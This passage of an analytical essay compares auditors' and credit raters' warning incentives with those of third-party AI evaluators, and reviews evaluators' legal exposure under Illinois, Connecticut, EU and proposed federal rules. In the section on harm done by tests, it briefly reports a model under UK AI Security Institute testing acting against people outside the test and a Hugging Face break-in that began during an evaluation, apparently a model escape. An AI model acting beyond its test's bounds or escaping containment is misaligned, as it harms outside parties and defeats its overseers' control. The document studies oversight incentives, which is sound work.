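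Enron is weaker evidence about lawsuits than the changes in state law, because auditors came under other pressures at the same time. Newspapers and politicians attacked the profession, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB, which began inspecting audit firms. The Act and the inspections were still in place in 2006, so neither can easily explain why warnings rose and then fell back by that year. Auditors' fear of a scandal may have faded over the same period. *Once Bitten Once Shy* (2016) makes the related argument that a large audit failure may lead auditors to overestimate the chance of another. They could then warn more often even if the legal risk hadn't changed.

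Rickling and colleagues studied 305 US companies that went bankrupt after audits from 2008 to 2014. Auditors warned more often during the financial crisis and for two years afterwards, before the effect faded, mainly among the Big Four. Companies were in worse shape, regulators had told auditors to be careful, and litigation against audit firms increased. Warnings can therefore surge after a shock even if the rules on who may sue stay the same, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole post-Enron rise to the law.

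### Evidence that liability matters less

A change in UK law allowed audit firms to become limited liability partnerships, which protect a partner's house and savings from claims caused by another partner's mistakes. Lennox and Li (2012) found no change in auditors' reporting when firms took up this protection.

Firth and colleagues (2012) found the opposite in China, where some audit firms were partnerships with unlimited liability and others were limited companies. Auditors in the partnerships were more likely to issue modified reports, which include going-concern warnings and other criticisms of the accounts.

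Both results may be right. A British firm that gained limited liability could still lose its own capital and its reputation in a big lawsuit, so its partners had plenty of reason to be careful. In China, where an auditor's reputation probably counted for less, the partners' own money may have mattered more. But the Chinese firms also differed in other ways, and cautious auditors may have been more willing to work in a partnership. The evidence from California and New Jersey is more convincing because auditors didn't choose the changes there.

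A newer rule gives another reason for doubt. In 2015 the PCAOB decided to make audit firms publicly name the partner in charge of each audit, and some people feared that this would lead to more lawsuits. If the rule had made partners more afraid of missing a failure, warnings should have increased. Buslepp and McCarthy found that the Big Four instead issued fewer of them, and attribute the change to partners' concern for their own reputations. A partner whose name is public may want to avoid false alarms as well as misses, or may worry that prospective clients will avoid someone known for giving warnings.

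### Whether a warning protects the auditor

Liability encourages warnings only if investors sue less often, or win less, when the auditor has warned. The same would be true of AI evaluators.

Comparing lawsuit rates with and without warnings can make warnings appear to attract lawsuits even when they prevent them, because auditors warn most often about the companies that investors are most likely to sue over. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 risky companies and 1,000 safer ones, a warning might halve the chance that investors sue the auditor, from 40% to 20% for the risky companies and from 4% to 2% for the safer ones. If auditors warned about 80% of the risky companies and 5% of the safer ones, investors would sue in about 19% of the cases with a warning and 10% of those without.

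Kaplan and Williams (2013), in *Do going concern audit reports protect auditors from litigation?*, tried to separate the two effects with simultaneous equations. In simplified form, the equations are:

warning = a × (risk of a lawsuit) + other causes of warnings

lawsuit = b × (warning) + other causes of lawsuits

Auditors may issue more going-concern warnings when they fear lawsuits, in which case the effect of lawsuit risk on warnings (a) is positive. Warnings may also protect auditors from being sued, in which case the effect of warnings on lawsuits (b) is negative. To estimate b, researchers need a factor that makes a warning more likely but affects lawsuits only through the warning.

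Suppose some audit offices warn more readily than others, for reasons that don't affect whether investors sue. If their clients are 40 percentage points more likely to get a warning, and the auditor is 4 points less likely to be sued, then each warning reduces the chance of a lawsuit by about 10 points. To estimate a, the effect of lawsuit risk on warnings, researchers need something that affects warnings only through the risk of a lawsuit. The method fails if these assumptions are wrong. For instance, if the offices that warn readily also do better audits, the better audits might be why they are sued less.

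Kaplan and Williams found that auditors were more likely to issue a going-concern warning when their risk of a lawsuit was higher, and that a warning made a lawsuit against them less likely. When investors did sue, auditors who had warned were less likely to pay a large settlement.

According to W. P. Carey Magazine's *Breaking bad news may deter suits* (2013), the researchers began with 1,211 public companies involved in class-action lawsuits between 1986 and 2009 and narrowed these to 147 financially stressed clients of major audit firms. They found the outcomes of 127 lawsuits. Auditors had warned in about a third of the cases. The researchers counted settlements above $2 million as large. It was less clear whether warnings led to more dismissals or more small settlements, perhaps because some auditors pay a small sum to end a weak case.

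These results support the idea that auditors can use warnings as insurance. They also show why liability might produce poor warnings. A warning issued before a failure protects the auditor whatever the reasons for it, so an auditor who warns about every doubtful client is as well protected as one who investigates carefully. The main limit on this strategy is the loss of clients. The evidence comes from major audit firms, so smaller ones might get more or less protection.

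### Whether more warnings are better warnings

The study of federal judges found that where Democratic appointees were more likely to control a panel, smaller audit firms raised more false alarms, meaning warnings about companies that did not go bankrupt within the year, but misses did not fall significantly. If the threat of lawsuits simply lowered the threshold for issuing a warning, misses should have fallen too.

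This result is less damning than it sounds. About nine in ten first warnings are false alarms, so almost any increase in warnings will produce more false alarms. A drop in misses is much harder to detect. In Blay and colleagues' data on distressed companies, 1.8% went bankrupt within a year, and auditors had missed 47% of those. That is about 180 bankruptcies and 85 misses per 10,000 companies. An increase of 0.88 percentage points in the warning rate would add 88 warnings. If a tenth of these were correct, misses would fall only to about 76, an improvement the study could easily have overlooked.

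Blay and colleagues calculated how often auditors in each state had issued first-time warnings to distressed companies in one year, then looked at how likely smaller audit firms in that state were to issue warnings the next year. Raising the state's rate by one standard deviation raised that likelihood by 0.7 percentage points, about 6% of the average rate of 12.2%. The researchers controlled for companies' finances and for local wages, unemployment and economic output.

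The table compares the states with the lowest and highest rates in the previous year. The false-alarm rates and the values of d, the measure of skill in the bell-curve model, are calculated from the study's counts and percentages.

| | States with the lowest earlier rates | States with the highest earlier rates |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed company-years | 1,129 | 2,202 |
| First-time warnings | 110 | 306 |
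| Warnings followed by bankruptcy | 10 | 14 |
| All bankruptcies | 20 | 28 |
| False-alarm rate | 9% | 13% |
| Miss rate | 50% | 50% |
| Implied d | 1.34 | 1.11 |

Auditors in the high-rate states warned more often but missed the same share of bankruptcies. In the model, this looks like a loss of skill rather than a lower threshold. The share of warnings that did not come true rose from 90.9% to 95.4%, although this difference was only marginally significant.

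Blay and colleagues doubt that lawsuits were the cause. Greater legal risk should reduce misses and affect large audit firms as well as small ones, but they found no effect among the Big Four. They think auditors give too much weight to warnings they have recently heard about. Seven of eight auditors interviewed said they knew about going-concern opinions on other public companies in their state. One manager at a small firm said that, from the client's perspective, "no one wants to be the first" to receive one.

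The evidence on misses is thin, however, because the two groups had only 48 bankruptcies between them. Even if the true miss rate had been 50% in one group and 30% in the other, a comparison of this size would have failed to detect the difference about 70% of the time. Another test, which tracked each state over time, suggested that misses rose after warnings became more common, but it rested on only 31 observations. The study is stronger evidence that extra warnings can be poor than that they never help.

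Evidence from the period after Enron is mixed. Fargher and Jiang studied Australian auditors before and after the corporate collapses of 2000 to 2002, which led to more litigation and higher insurance costs. Auditors became more likely to warn about financially stressed companies, but this seems to have reduced misses only slightly. In the United States, Foster and Ward found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, going-concern opinions became more useful for identifying which distressed companies would go bankrupt. They had expected this because the Act required more extensive audit work. If that explanation is right, the improvement came from better tests, which the fear of lawsuits alone doesn't guarantee.

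### Credit raters after 2010

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Like auditors, they are usually paid by the companies they judge, and investors who lose money complain about ratings that were too high. The agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that failed in the financial crisis. In response, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier for investors to sue the agencies and gave regulators more power to punish them. The new penalties fell mainly on ratings that proved too high, so the cost of rating too high rose much more than the cost of rating too low.

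Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Dodd-Frank Act. After the Act, rating agencies gave lower ratings and raised more false alarms, defined as ratings below investment grade for companies that did not default within a year. The researchers found no evidence that ratings became more accurate. Neither the business cycle nor changes in the companies' characteristics explained the results.

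Because the Act covered the whole country at once, the study has no comparison group like the states that kept their old rules when California changed its own. The agencies had also just suffered a humiliating failure, and Dimitrov and colleagues think they were protecting their reputations. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch, the smallest of the three main agencies, had a low market share, and Dimitrov and colleagues argue that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had more reputation to protect there. For both reasons, it is hard to say how much of the change came from the threat of lawsuits alone.

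Investors seem to have noticed the change. After the Act, they reacted less to downgrades than before, as one would expect if more downgrades were precautionary. The agencies' extra caution thus made it harder to alert investors when a company really was in trouble.

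## The legal exposure of AI evaluators

As of early December 2026, nobody is publicly known to have sued a third-party evaluator, or threatened to, over a dangerous-capability finding. Estimates of evaluators' legal risk therefore rest on general law, a few contract terms and a handful of new statutes and bills. For now, developers probably pose a greater legal risk to most private evaluators than people harmed by AI do.

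### Lawsuits over a warning

If a developer loses customers or its share price falls after a warning, it could sue the evaluator for defamation or for trade libel, which covers false statements about a product. In the United States it would generally have to prove that the finding was false, which is difficult because failing to reproduce a result doesn't show that a model lacks the capability. A famous company would usually also have to show that the evaluator knew the finding was false or seriously doubted it.

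The loudspeaker maker Bose couldn't show this when it sued the publisher of *Consumer Reports* over a critical review from 1970. The US Supreme Court ruled for the publisher in 1984, after more than a decade of litigation. A small research organisation might not survive such a long case, even if it won. Many states now allow early dismissal of weak suits over statements on public issues, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

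A precautionary finding is even harder to challenge, because the developer would have to show that the evaluator could have ruled the danger out. An evaluator worried about defamation therefore has another reason to choose a precautionary finding over a full warning.

Suing also has drawbacks for the developer. The case would draw attention to the warning, and the evaluator's lawyers could demand the developer's internal test results. A developer can punish an evaluator more quietly by not working with it again.

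### Breach of confidentiality

A developer can win a contract claim more easily, because it doesn't have to prove that the finding was false. Evaluators see unreleased models and other secrets under contracts that can restrict what they publish, as METR's contract did for its GPT-5 report. An evaluator that published without the developer's required approval could owe damages, or a court could order it to withdraw the report, even if the report was accurate.

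The threat of a contract claim discourages publication much more than it discourages private warnings. An evaluator can still tell the developer everything it found, so a warning will probably reach the developer but not the public, as happened when Deloitte privately warned the managers of Mexx.

### Lawsuits over a miss

If an evaluator reports no dangerous capability and someone then uses the model to hurt people, the victims could sue the evaluator for negligence. The rules that protect financial auditors from lawsuits by outsiders mostly apply to claims for lost money, and courts are generally more willing to hear claims about physical injury. In 1969, for example, a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in a new pair of shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval.

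Victims of an AI-assisted attack would have a harder case than the shopper. They would need to show that the evaluator was careless, not merely wrong, and that a warning would have changed what the developer did. Someone else's crime would usually be the more direct cause of the injury. An evaluator that had only a week of access and said so in its report could argue that it did what was possible. Victims would probably sue the developer first and add the evaluator if the developer couldn't pay.

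Investors could also sue an evaluator. Most US securities claims against auditors or evaluators require proof of intent to deceive, so a careless evaluator would usually be safe. But if an evaluator agrees to be named as an expert in the registration document of a company selling shares to the public, investors can sue over errors in the evaluator's part without proving intent. The evaluator then has to show that it investigated reasonably. An evaluator could avoid this risk by refusing to let a developer use its report that way.

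### Harm done by the test itself

AI evaluators can accidentally harm people outside a test, because they give capable models difficult goals and sometimes turn off the safeguards. In July 2026, a model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing acted against people outside the test, though the institute says no harm resulted. Financial auditors don't run a comparable risk, since examining one company's loans can't accidentally cause a default at another.

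The break-in at Hugging Face in the same month also began during an evaluation, which OpenAI was running on its own models. California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A victim could make much the same argument against a third-party evaluator that let a model escape. Such a case would avoid the hardest part of a lawsuit over a miss, because the evaluator itself would have started the process that caused the harm.

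The evaluator runs this risk whatever it later reports, so the risk doesn't directly change the reporting threshold. But it makes every test more expensive. Evaluators can respond by testing more cautiously, for instance by keeping the model off the internet or leaving some safeguards on. These precautions are often sensible, but they can make a test less informative. In the earlier worked example with equal costs, cutting d (how well the test separates dangerous models from harmless ones) from 1.5 to 1 would raise the miss rate from 57% to 81%.

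### Why small evaluators fear developers more

An evaluator can't pay more in damages than its assets and insurance cover. Suppose a false alarm carries a 10% chance of a lawsuit that costs $2 million to defend, for an expected cost of $200,000. Suppose also that a miss carries a 2% chance that the model does $1 billion in damage and a court holds the evaluator responsible for all of it. An evaluator that could pay the full amount would face an expected cost of $20 million from a miss, and its reporting threshold would be about 1%. For an evaluator with only $10 million in assets and insurance, the expected cost of a miss falls to $200,000 and the threshold rises to 50%.

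The developer might also sue over a correct warning. If that adds $100,000 to the expected cost of a correct warning, the extra cost of a miss falls to $100,000 and the threshold rises to 67%. The probabilities here are invented, but under any realistic numbers, limited capital makes the evaluator less afraid of victims' lawsuits. It has little effect on the fear of a developer's lawsuit, because $2 million in legal bills is well within what the evaluator can lose.

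Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, similarly argues that the largest harms AI might cause far exceed what AI developers would fetch in liquidation, and that any part of a court judgment above that amount adds no deterrence. For comparison, COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Most evaluators are far smaller than the companies they test, so a much smaller judgment would exceed what they could pay.

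A developer is also more likely to sue than victims are. The developer learns of a warning immediately, has a contract with the evaluator and can afford lawyers. Victims can sue only after a disaster, perhaps years later, when the evaluator may no longer exist. Most private evaluators therefore probably now fear being sued by the developer more than by victims, though nobody has measured either fear.

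Government evaluators are mostly insulated from the legal risks of both errors. Taxpayers cover AISI's legal bills, so a lawsuit wouldn't threaten its survival as it could a small charity's. In the United States, the law that lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence excludes claims based on libel or misrepresentation, so a federal agency that tested models would have some protection whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Political pressure could still affect what such an agency publishes.

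Non-profit evaluators fit the example above most closely, because they have little money for victims to win, but a long defence against a developer could close them. Commercial firms fit it less clearly. They can buy insurance, and their contracts may cap what the developer can claim or make the developer pay their legal costs. But such a cap doesn't limit claims by injured people who weren't party to the contract. If large audit or certification firms enter this market, they will have much more to lose from a miss, and legal risk may lead them to warn more readily than small evaluators do.

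### Illinois: audits without immunity

Illinois was the first state to require regular independent audits of frontier AI, the most capable models. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Similar laws in California and New York don't require independent audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, but may restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to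 read documents on site and impose confidentiality terms.

The auditor has to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's main section, whose requirements include publishing and following a safety framework. It doesn't have to decide whether a model is dangerous, so it could correctly report compliance even if the developer's own tests had missed a dangerous capability. Victims who sued the auditor over that capability would first have to persuade a court that finding it was part of the auditor's job.

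The Act still gives outsiders some grounds to claim that they relied on the audit report, because the lead auditor must sign it and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which don't yet exist for AI, so auditors will find it hard to know in advance what a court would consider careless.

The Act sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can seek these fines, and only from the developer. The Act doesn't give private citizens a right to sue over violations, but it preserves their other legal remedies and gives the auditor no immunity, so claims for negligence, defamation and breach of contract remain possible.

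### The FRONTIER Act: immunity for misses

A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would treat evaluators very differently. It would make the largest developers hire an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The bill is far from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since 23 July 2026, when members of both parties introduced it and the House referred it to two committees.

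A licensed verifier would have to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, a much broader question than whether the model has a particular capability. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. It would have seven days to report that an earlier reassuring conclusion no longer held, and 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend the model.

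These duties would make private warnings much less of a problem, at least as far as the government is concerned. They should also help verifiers if developers sue, because a developer would struggle to win damages over a report that federal law required. But the bill doesn't expressly protect verifiers from a developer's lawsuit over an adverse finding.

It explicitly gives verifiers very broad protection against lawsuits over a miss. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier for losses from a catastrophic risk that materialised in a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that followed its legal obligations could not be guilty of it. Even a verifier that deliberately hid a danger would apparently owe nothing for property damage.

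The immunity has odd limits. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Read literally, the bill could leave a verifier open to a lawsuit over a $200 million cyberattack but not over a $2 billion one. The immunity probably wouldn't cover most harm from a verifier's own tests either, since most accidents would fall far below these thresholds and the definition refers to what the developer does with a model.

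Specialists could be more exposed to lawsuits than the verifiers that hire them. The bill lets a verifier subcontract part of an assessment and holds the subcontractor to all the same obligations, but the immunity clause mentions only licensed verifiers. A court might extend the immunity to subcontractors, since they would "stand in the place" of the verifier. If it did not, a small biosecurity group that ran one set of tests could be easier to sue than the organisation that signed the report. The bill also requires large developers to undergo an annual compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, and gives those auditors no immunity.

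### Losing a licence

Immunity would remove most of a verifier's legal reason to fear a miss, but the bill would replace it with the threat of losing its licence. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence if it found that models the verifier had approved fell short of acceptable risk mitigation, even if no disaster had occurred. The department could also order a new assessment at any time to check an earlier result, which could expose misses.

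A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't make them. The defence resembles the protection that a going-concern opinion gives an auditor when a company fails, and it has a similar drawback, because a cautious verifier might list every conceivable weakness in each report. The verifier would also have to recommend adequate fixes, so a vague list wouldn't be enough.

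In the earlier example, suppose a licence is worth $5 million and a miss carries a 10% chance of losing it. The expected loss is $500,000, compared with $200,000 from victims' lawsuits against an evaluator with $10 million. If the verifier has immunity but still faces the developer's lawsuits, its threshold falls from 67% to 33%. A modest penalty that regulators actually impose can therefore matter more than an enormous one the verifier could never pay. With immunity and no licence to lose, the verifier in this example would have no legal reason to warn.

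Weil doubts that the threat of losing a licence will be enough to deter verifiers from being lenient. Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, which rewards leniency, and regulators would need considerable expertise to notice it. Weil argues that a government with that expertise would have much less reason to use private verifiers. This objection seems strongest for judgments about overall risk. Checking a narrow result, such as whether a model can break into a specified network, takes less expertise than judging a whole safety programme, so regulators could probably catch some misses even if they couldn't do the verifier's job.

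The bill would also block states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the Illinois law among the clause's targets. The summary describes the verifiers' duties but doesn't mention their immunity. If Congress passed the bill as written, a verifier of the largest developers would have federal immunity, while an auditor doing the compliance work that Illinois now requires would have none.

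### Connecticut, California and the EU

Connecticut has taken a more limited approach. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026) dates the state's AI law to 27 May 2026. An April analysis of the bill by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes a pilot programme, running from July 2027 to June 2030, in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how it will measure the results. The state then agrees terms with each verifier separately, so two approved verifiers could apply different standards.

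Verification would mainly help the developer. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the developer could show the court that a verifier had approved the model, provided the harm was within the scope of the approval. The developer would lose this option if it had acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required fix. It could never use the approval as evidence in a case brought by the state.

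The analysis doesn't describe any immunity for verifiers. Their work could even attract more legal attention under this arrangement, because if a developer relied on an approval, the victim's lawyers would have a reason to look for mistakes in it. The state could also withdraw a verifier's status if a model the verifier had approved caused the type of harm the programme was meant to prevent and the harm revealed a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. Unlike removal under the FRONTIER Act, removal on this ground requires that someone has already suffered harm.

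California considered giving developers much stronger protection. According to Weil, SB 813 would have shielded a developer from injury claims if it met standards set by a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session, though Weil expects similar proposals to return, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. Shielding developers could lead more victims to sue evaluators instead.

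The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in place since 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it promise not to take legal action against outside evaluators who test their released models and publish the results, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as responsible disclosure. This promise lowers the cost of a false alarm, so by the cost formula it should encourage warnings. The FRONTIER Act's immunity should discourage them because it lowers the cost of a miss, leaving aside the effect of licensing. Neither the code nor a developer's promise can stop injured people from suing an evaluator.

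### Turning down the riskiest models

An evaluator can avoid all these lawsuits by refusing the job. In the earlier example, the evaluator accepted a job worth 0.3 and expected its errors to cost 0.15. It would refuse the same job if the risk of causing harm during the test added more than 0.15 to its expected costs. Both kinds of cost are highest for the most capable models, so evaluators have the strongest reason to refuse to test the models for which outside testing would be most useful.

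No public count of such refusals exists. An evaluator has little reason to announce that it turned down a client, and a developer has even less reason to reveal that nobody would test its model. Refusals would also be hard to tell apart from a shortage of qualified evaluators.

Heavy liability could also change who accepts the work. A large firm with $500 million to lose may decide not to test a dangerous model, while a firm with almost no assets can take the job, collect the fee and close if something goes wrong. Requiring evaluators to carry insurance would make this harder but would also raise the price of testing. Brundage and colleagues recommend legally protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, while taking care not to create a "liability gap".

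When evaluators turn down work, the effect depends on whether the developer can legally proceed without them. Under the EU code, outside evaluators should normally test the riskiest models, but a developer is exempt if it searched early and still can't appoint a qualified one. If evaluators refuse a model because it is too dangerous to test, the developer may therefore be able to release it with only internal tests. The Illinois law has no such exception for its annual audit, so a developer that can't hire an auditor risks a fine. That gives it a reason to offer better terms, such as higher fees or a promise to cover the auditor's legal costs.

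## Losing the client, losing access

An auditor or AI evaluator can lose a client by giving a warning. Auditors face this risk because the company they judge pays them and can replace them. For AI evaluators, the bigger loss is often access to the developer's models.

### Dismissal after a warning

Chow and Rice (1982) found that US companies changed auditors more often after an unfavourable opinion than after a clean one. Carey, Geiger and O'Connell (2008) found a similar pattern among Australian companies that survived after their first going-concern opinion.

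These results don't prove that companies punish auditors for warnings, because a company in trouble may switch to a cheaper auditor, or its new owners may prefer another firm. Dismissals are also uncommon. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) reports 828 dismissals in 19,273 US company-years from 1996 to 1998, or 4.3%. Even if a warning doubled that rate, more than nine in ten auditors who issued one would keep the client.

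Belgium provides a better comparison because companies there must engage an auditor for three years at a time, so the threat of replacement is most credible in the third year. In *Going-Concern Opinions, Auditor Switching, and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Effect*, Vanstraelen (2003) found that clients were four times as likely to switch auditors at the end of the term if they received a going-concern opinion in the final year as if they received one in the first two.

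All the companies in that comparison had received a warning, so financial trouble alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But a company that got its warning in the first year had two more years to recover or settle its differences with its auditor. The size of the effect also depends on the initial chance of switching, since four times 5% is still only 20%.

### How companies shop for opinions

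Dismissing an auditor helps a company's managers only if the next one is more lenient. Krishnan (1994) and other US researchers compared the departing auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. They found that opinions did not generally improve after the switch, and concluded that opinion shopping was futile.

That comparison can miss successful shopping. Suppose 100 companies are getting weaker, and none received a warning last year. This year their current auditors would warn about 50 of them, and new auditors would warn about 30. If all 100 companies switch, 20 fewer receive a warning than if they had stayed. But the comparison shows only that warnings rose from zero to 30, so switching seems to have made things worse.

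Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, avoided this problem by estimating the opinion each UK company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about switching. The method has three steps:

1. Use data on companies that switched and companies that didn't to estimate how the chance of an unfavourable opinion depends on a company's finances, its previous opinion and whether it has a new auditor.
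2. For each company, calculate that chance twice, once with its current auditor and once with a new one.
3. Test whether companies are more likely to switch when a new auditor would be less likely to give an unfavourable opinion.

UK companies tended to keep or replace their auditor depending on which choice lowered their chance of an unfavourable opinion. When Lennox, like the US researchers, left out the companies that kept their auditors, the evidence of opinion shopping disappeared.

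Lennox also found opinion shopping in the US data, although disclosure rules seemed to make it harder there than in the UK. A listed US company had to disclose a change of auditor promptly, along with any recent disagreements or unfavourable opinions, while UK companies didn't have to notify the stock exchange. For an otherwise average company, an 18-point reduction in the chance of an unfavourable opinion would roughly double the chance of the auditor's dismissal, from 4.3% to about 8%.

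The table divides the US dismissals into those the model attributes to opinion shopping and the rest.

| | Opinion shopping | Other dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 142 | 686 |
| Average change in the chance of an unfavourable opinion | Down 18.0 points | Up 1.7 points |
| Median time from dismissal to the end of the accounting year | 28 days | 85 days |
| Approved by the audit committee, where one existed | 37.8% | 64.7% |

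Across all 828 dismissals, the average reduction is less than two percentage points. The before-and-after studies could easily have missed an effect that small, even though the companies that shopped gained a lot.

Companies that shopped for a better audit opinion dismissed their auditors later in the year. They may have waited until they were fairly sure they would get a bad opinion, or they may have needed time to find a lenient replacement. A late change also gives the new auditor less time to find problems.

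The estimate that 17% of dismissals were opinion shopping is rough because the model counts a dismissal as shopping whenever it predicts a lower chance of an unfavourable opinion, even if the managers only wanted a lower fee. Lower fees were the most common reason among the 163 companies that gave one. Leaving those companies out barely changed the link between dismissals and predicted opinions, which suggests that other motives didn't produce the result.

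A more serious problem is that the model can't include what only the managers know. New auditors were more lenient mainly with companies whose previous opinion had been unfavourable. If the companies that switched were the ones about to recover, the new auditors' milder opinions may have been correct.

### Whether shopping harms investors

Opinion shopping does more harm when a company escapes a deserved warning than when it escapes a false alarm. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) summarises research finding that troubled companies benefit from shopping, probably at investors' expense. A company can also shop by staying with a lenient auditor, and outsiders would not notice.

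*Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) presents a more benign case. Between 2000 and 2017, some US companies avoided going-concern opinions by moving to another office of the same audit firm. This was more common among companies with a low risk of bankruptcy, and they tended to choose offices that raised few false alarms. Companies that avoided an opinion this way later had higher-quality accounts than those that tried to shop for a better opinion and failed.

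New auditors may make more mistakes because they know the company less well. Lennox (1998), in *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, found that switching made UK audit reports less accurate for this reason. Lennox still concluded that managers' use of switching was not necessarily against investors' interests.

An AI developer that drops its evaluator may likewise be trying to hide a danger or to avoid a bad test. Outsiders can't tell which without a measure of the evaluator's accuracy, and nobody has one yet.

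### Whether the threat changes opinions

The fear of losing a client may make auditors less willing to warn that a company is in trouble. Kida (1980) looked for evidence of this by asking experienced auditors to judge companies from their financial ratios. The auditors could usually identify the troubled companies but differed in how readily they would warn about them. Those least willing to warn had stronger expectations that a warning would lose them the client. This suggests a higher threshold for reporting rather than less skill, although some auditors may have cited the client to justify a reluctance that had other causes.

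An earlier study of auditors' actual reports under the Belgian three-year terms, Vanstraelen (2000), found that auditors were more willing to give an unfavourable report in the first two years of a term than in the last. This is strong evidence that the threat of losing the client matters, because a company's finances have no obvious reason to look better in the year its auditor comes up for renewal.

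Chen, Martin and Wang (2013) found that auditors were less likely to issue a going-concern opinion where executives had sold more of their own shares. Executives who have just sold shares can face awkward questions, or a lawsuit, if such an opinion follows, so they have a reason to put pressure on the auditor. The link was stronger for clients that mattered more to the auditor financially, and weaker where the audit committee was more independent.

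### Dependence on fees

Two studies found no evidence that auditors are more lenient with the clients that pay them most, which we would expect if auditors mainly feared losing income. Reynolds and Francis (2000) found that local offices of the largest US audit firms were, if anything, more likely to warn about their bigger clients. Li (2009) found no relationship between a client's importance and warnings in 2001, but by 2003, after the Enron scandal and the reforms that followed, auditors were more likely to warn about important clients.

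Chen, Sun and Wu (2010) found that individual auditors in China gave important clients fewer unfavourable opinions from 1995 to 2000. The pattern reversed from 2001 to 2004, after China strengthened its regulation of auditors and made it easier for investors to sue.

These results are consistent if both errors are worse for the auditor when the client is big. The auditor has more fees to lose by warning, but probably also faces a bigger lawsuit and a worse scandal if the client collapses without a warning. Fees matter more where the penalties for failing to warn are weak. Most private AI evaluators now have little legal reason to fear failing to warn, so Chinese auditors before 2001 may be a better guide to their behaviour than American auditors after Enron.

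Other researchers have studied non-audit fees, which companies pay their auditors for services such as tax advice and consulting. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. An auditor might go easy on a client's accounts to protect the consulting work.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between non-audit fees and going-concern opinions among 1,158 financially distressed US companies. But Sharma and Sidhu (2001) found that auditors of failed Australian companies were less likely to have warned when more of their fees came from non-audit services. Basioudis, Papakonstantinou and Geiger (2008) found a similar pattern among financially stressed UK companies.

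An auditor who wants to keep a client cares about what it will pay in future, so current fees may be the wrong thing to measure. Blay and Geiger (2013) found that distressed US companies that had not received a going-concern opinion paid their auditors more in later years than those that had. The companies could have been rewarding their auditors for not issuing the opinion, but they may also have been healthier and better able to pay.

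Competition makes it easier to replace an auditor. In *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, Newton, Persellin and colleagues studied auditors' opinions on whether a company's internal checks are good enough to prevent errors in its accounts. They found that companies successfully shopped for clean opinions, mainly in markets where audit firms competed hard. Competition might affect going-concern opinions in the same way, though those involve more guesswork about the future.

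### Directors who protect the auditor

An audit committee is a group of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its relationship with the auditor. Carcello and Neal (2003) studied companies that had received new going-concern opinions from the largest US audit firms. These companies were less likely to dismiss the auditor afterwards if the audit committee was more independent of management, had more experience governing companies and owned less of the company's stock.

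Lennox's US data support the same conclusion. Audit committees approved 37 of 98 dismissals that looked like opinion shopping, compared with 379 of 586 other dismissals. Lennox concluded that the committees were objecting to the suspect dismissals rather than staying out of the decision, because the number of committee meetings had no significant relationship with opinion shopping.

But their objections didn't stop the dismissals in this sample. Companies disclosed the committee's view only when they dismissed an auditor, so the data omit every case in which the committee prevented a dismissal. Independent members were also more likely to leave committees that disapproved of opinion shopping. They may have resigned in protest, or managers may have pushed them out.

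In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made the audit committees of companies listed in the US directly responsible for appointing the auditor and required all committee members to be independent. In contrast with earlier research, *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality* found no significant link between the committee's accounting expertise and dismissals after a going-concern opinion. This may be because the remaining differences between committees mattered less once all of them had to meet the stricter rules. The result doesn't show that committees stopped protecting auditors.

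### AI evaluators have fewer clients to lose

An audit firm with 200 equally valuable clients loses 0.5% of its business when one leaves. An AI evaluator that works with four developers loses a quarter of its access when one withdraws. The other three may also become wary after reading a harsh public report about a competitor.

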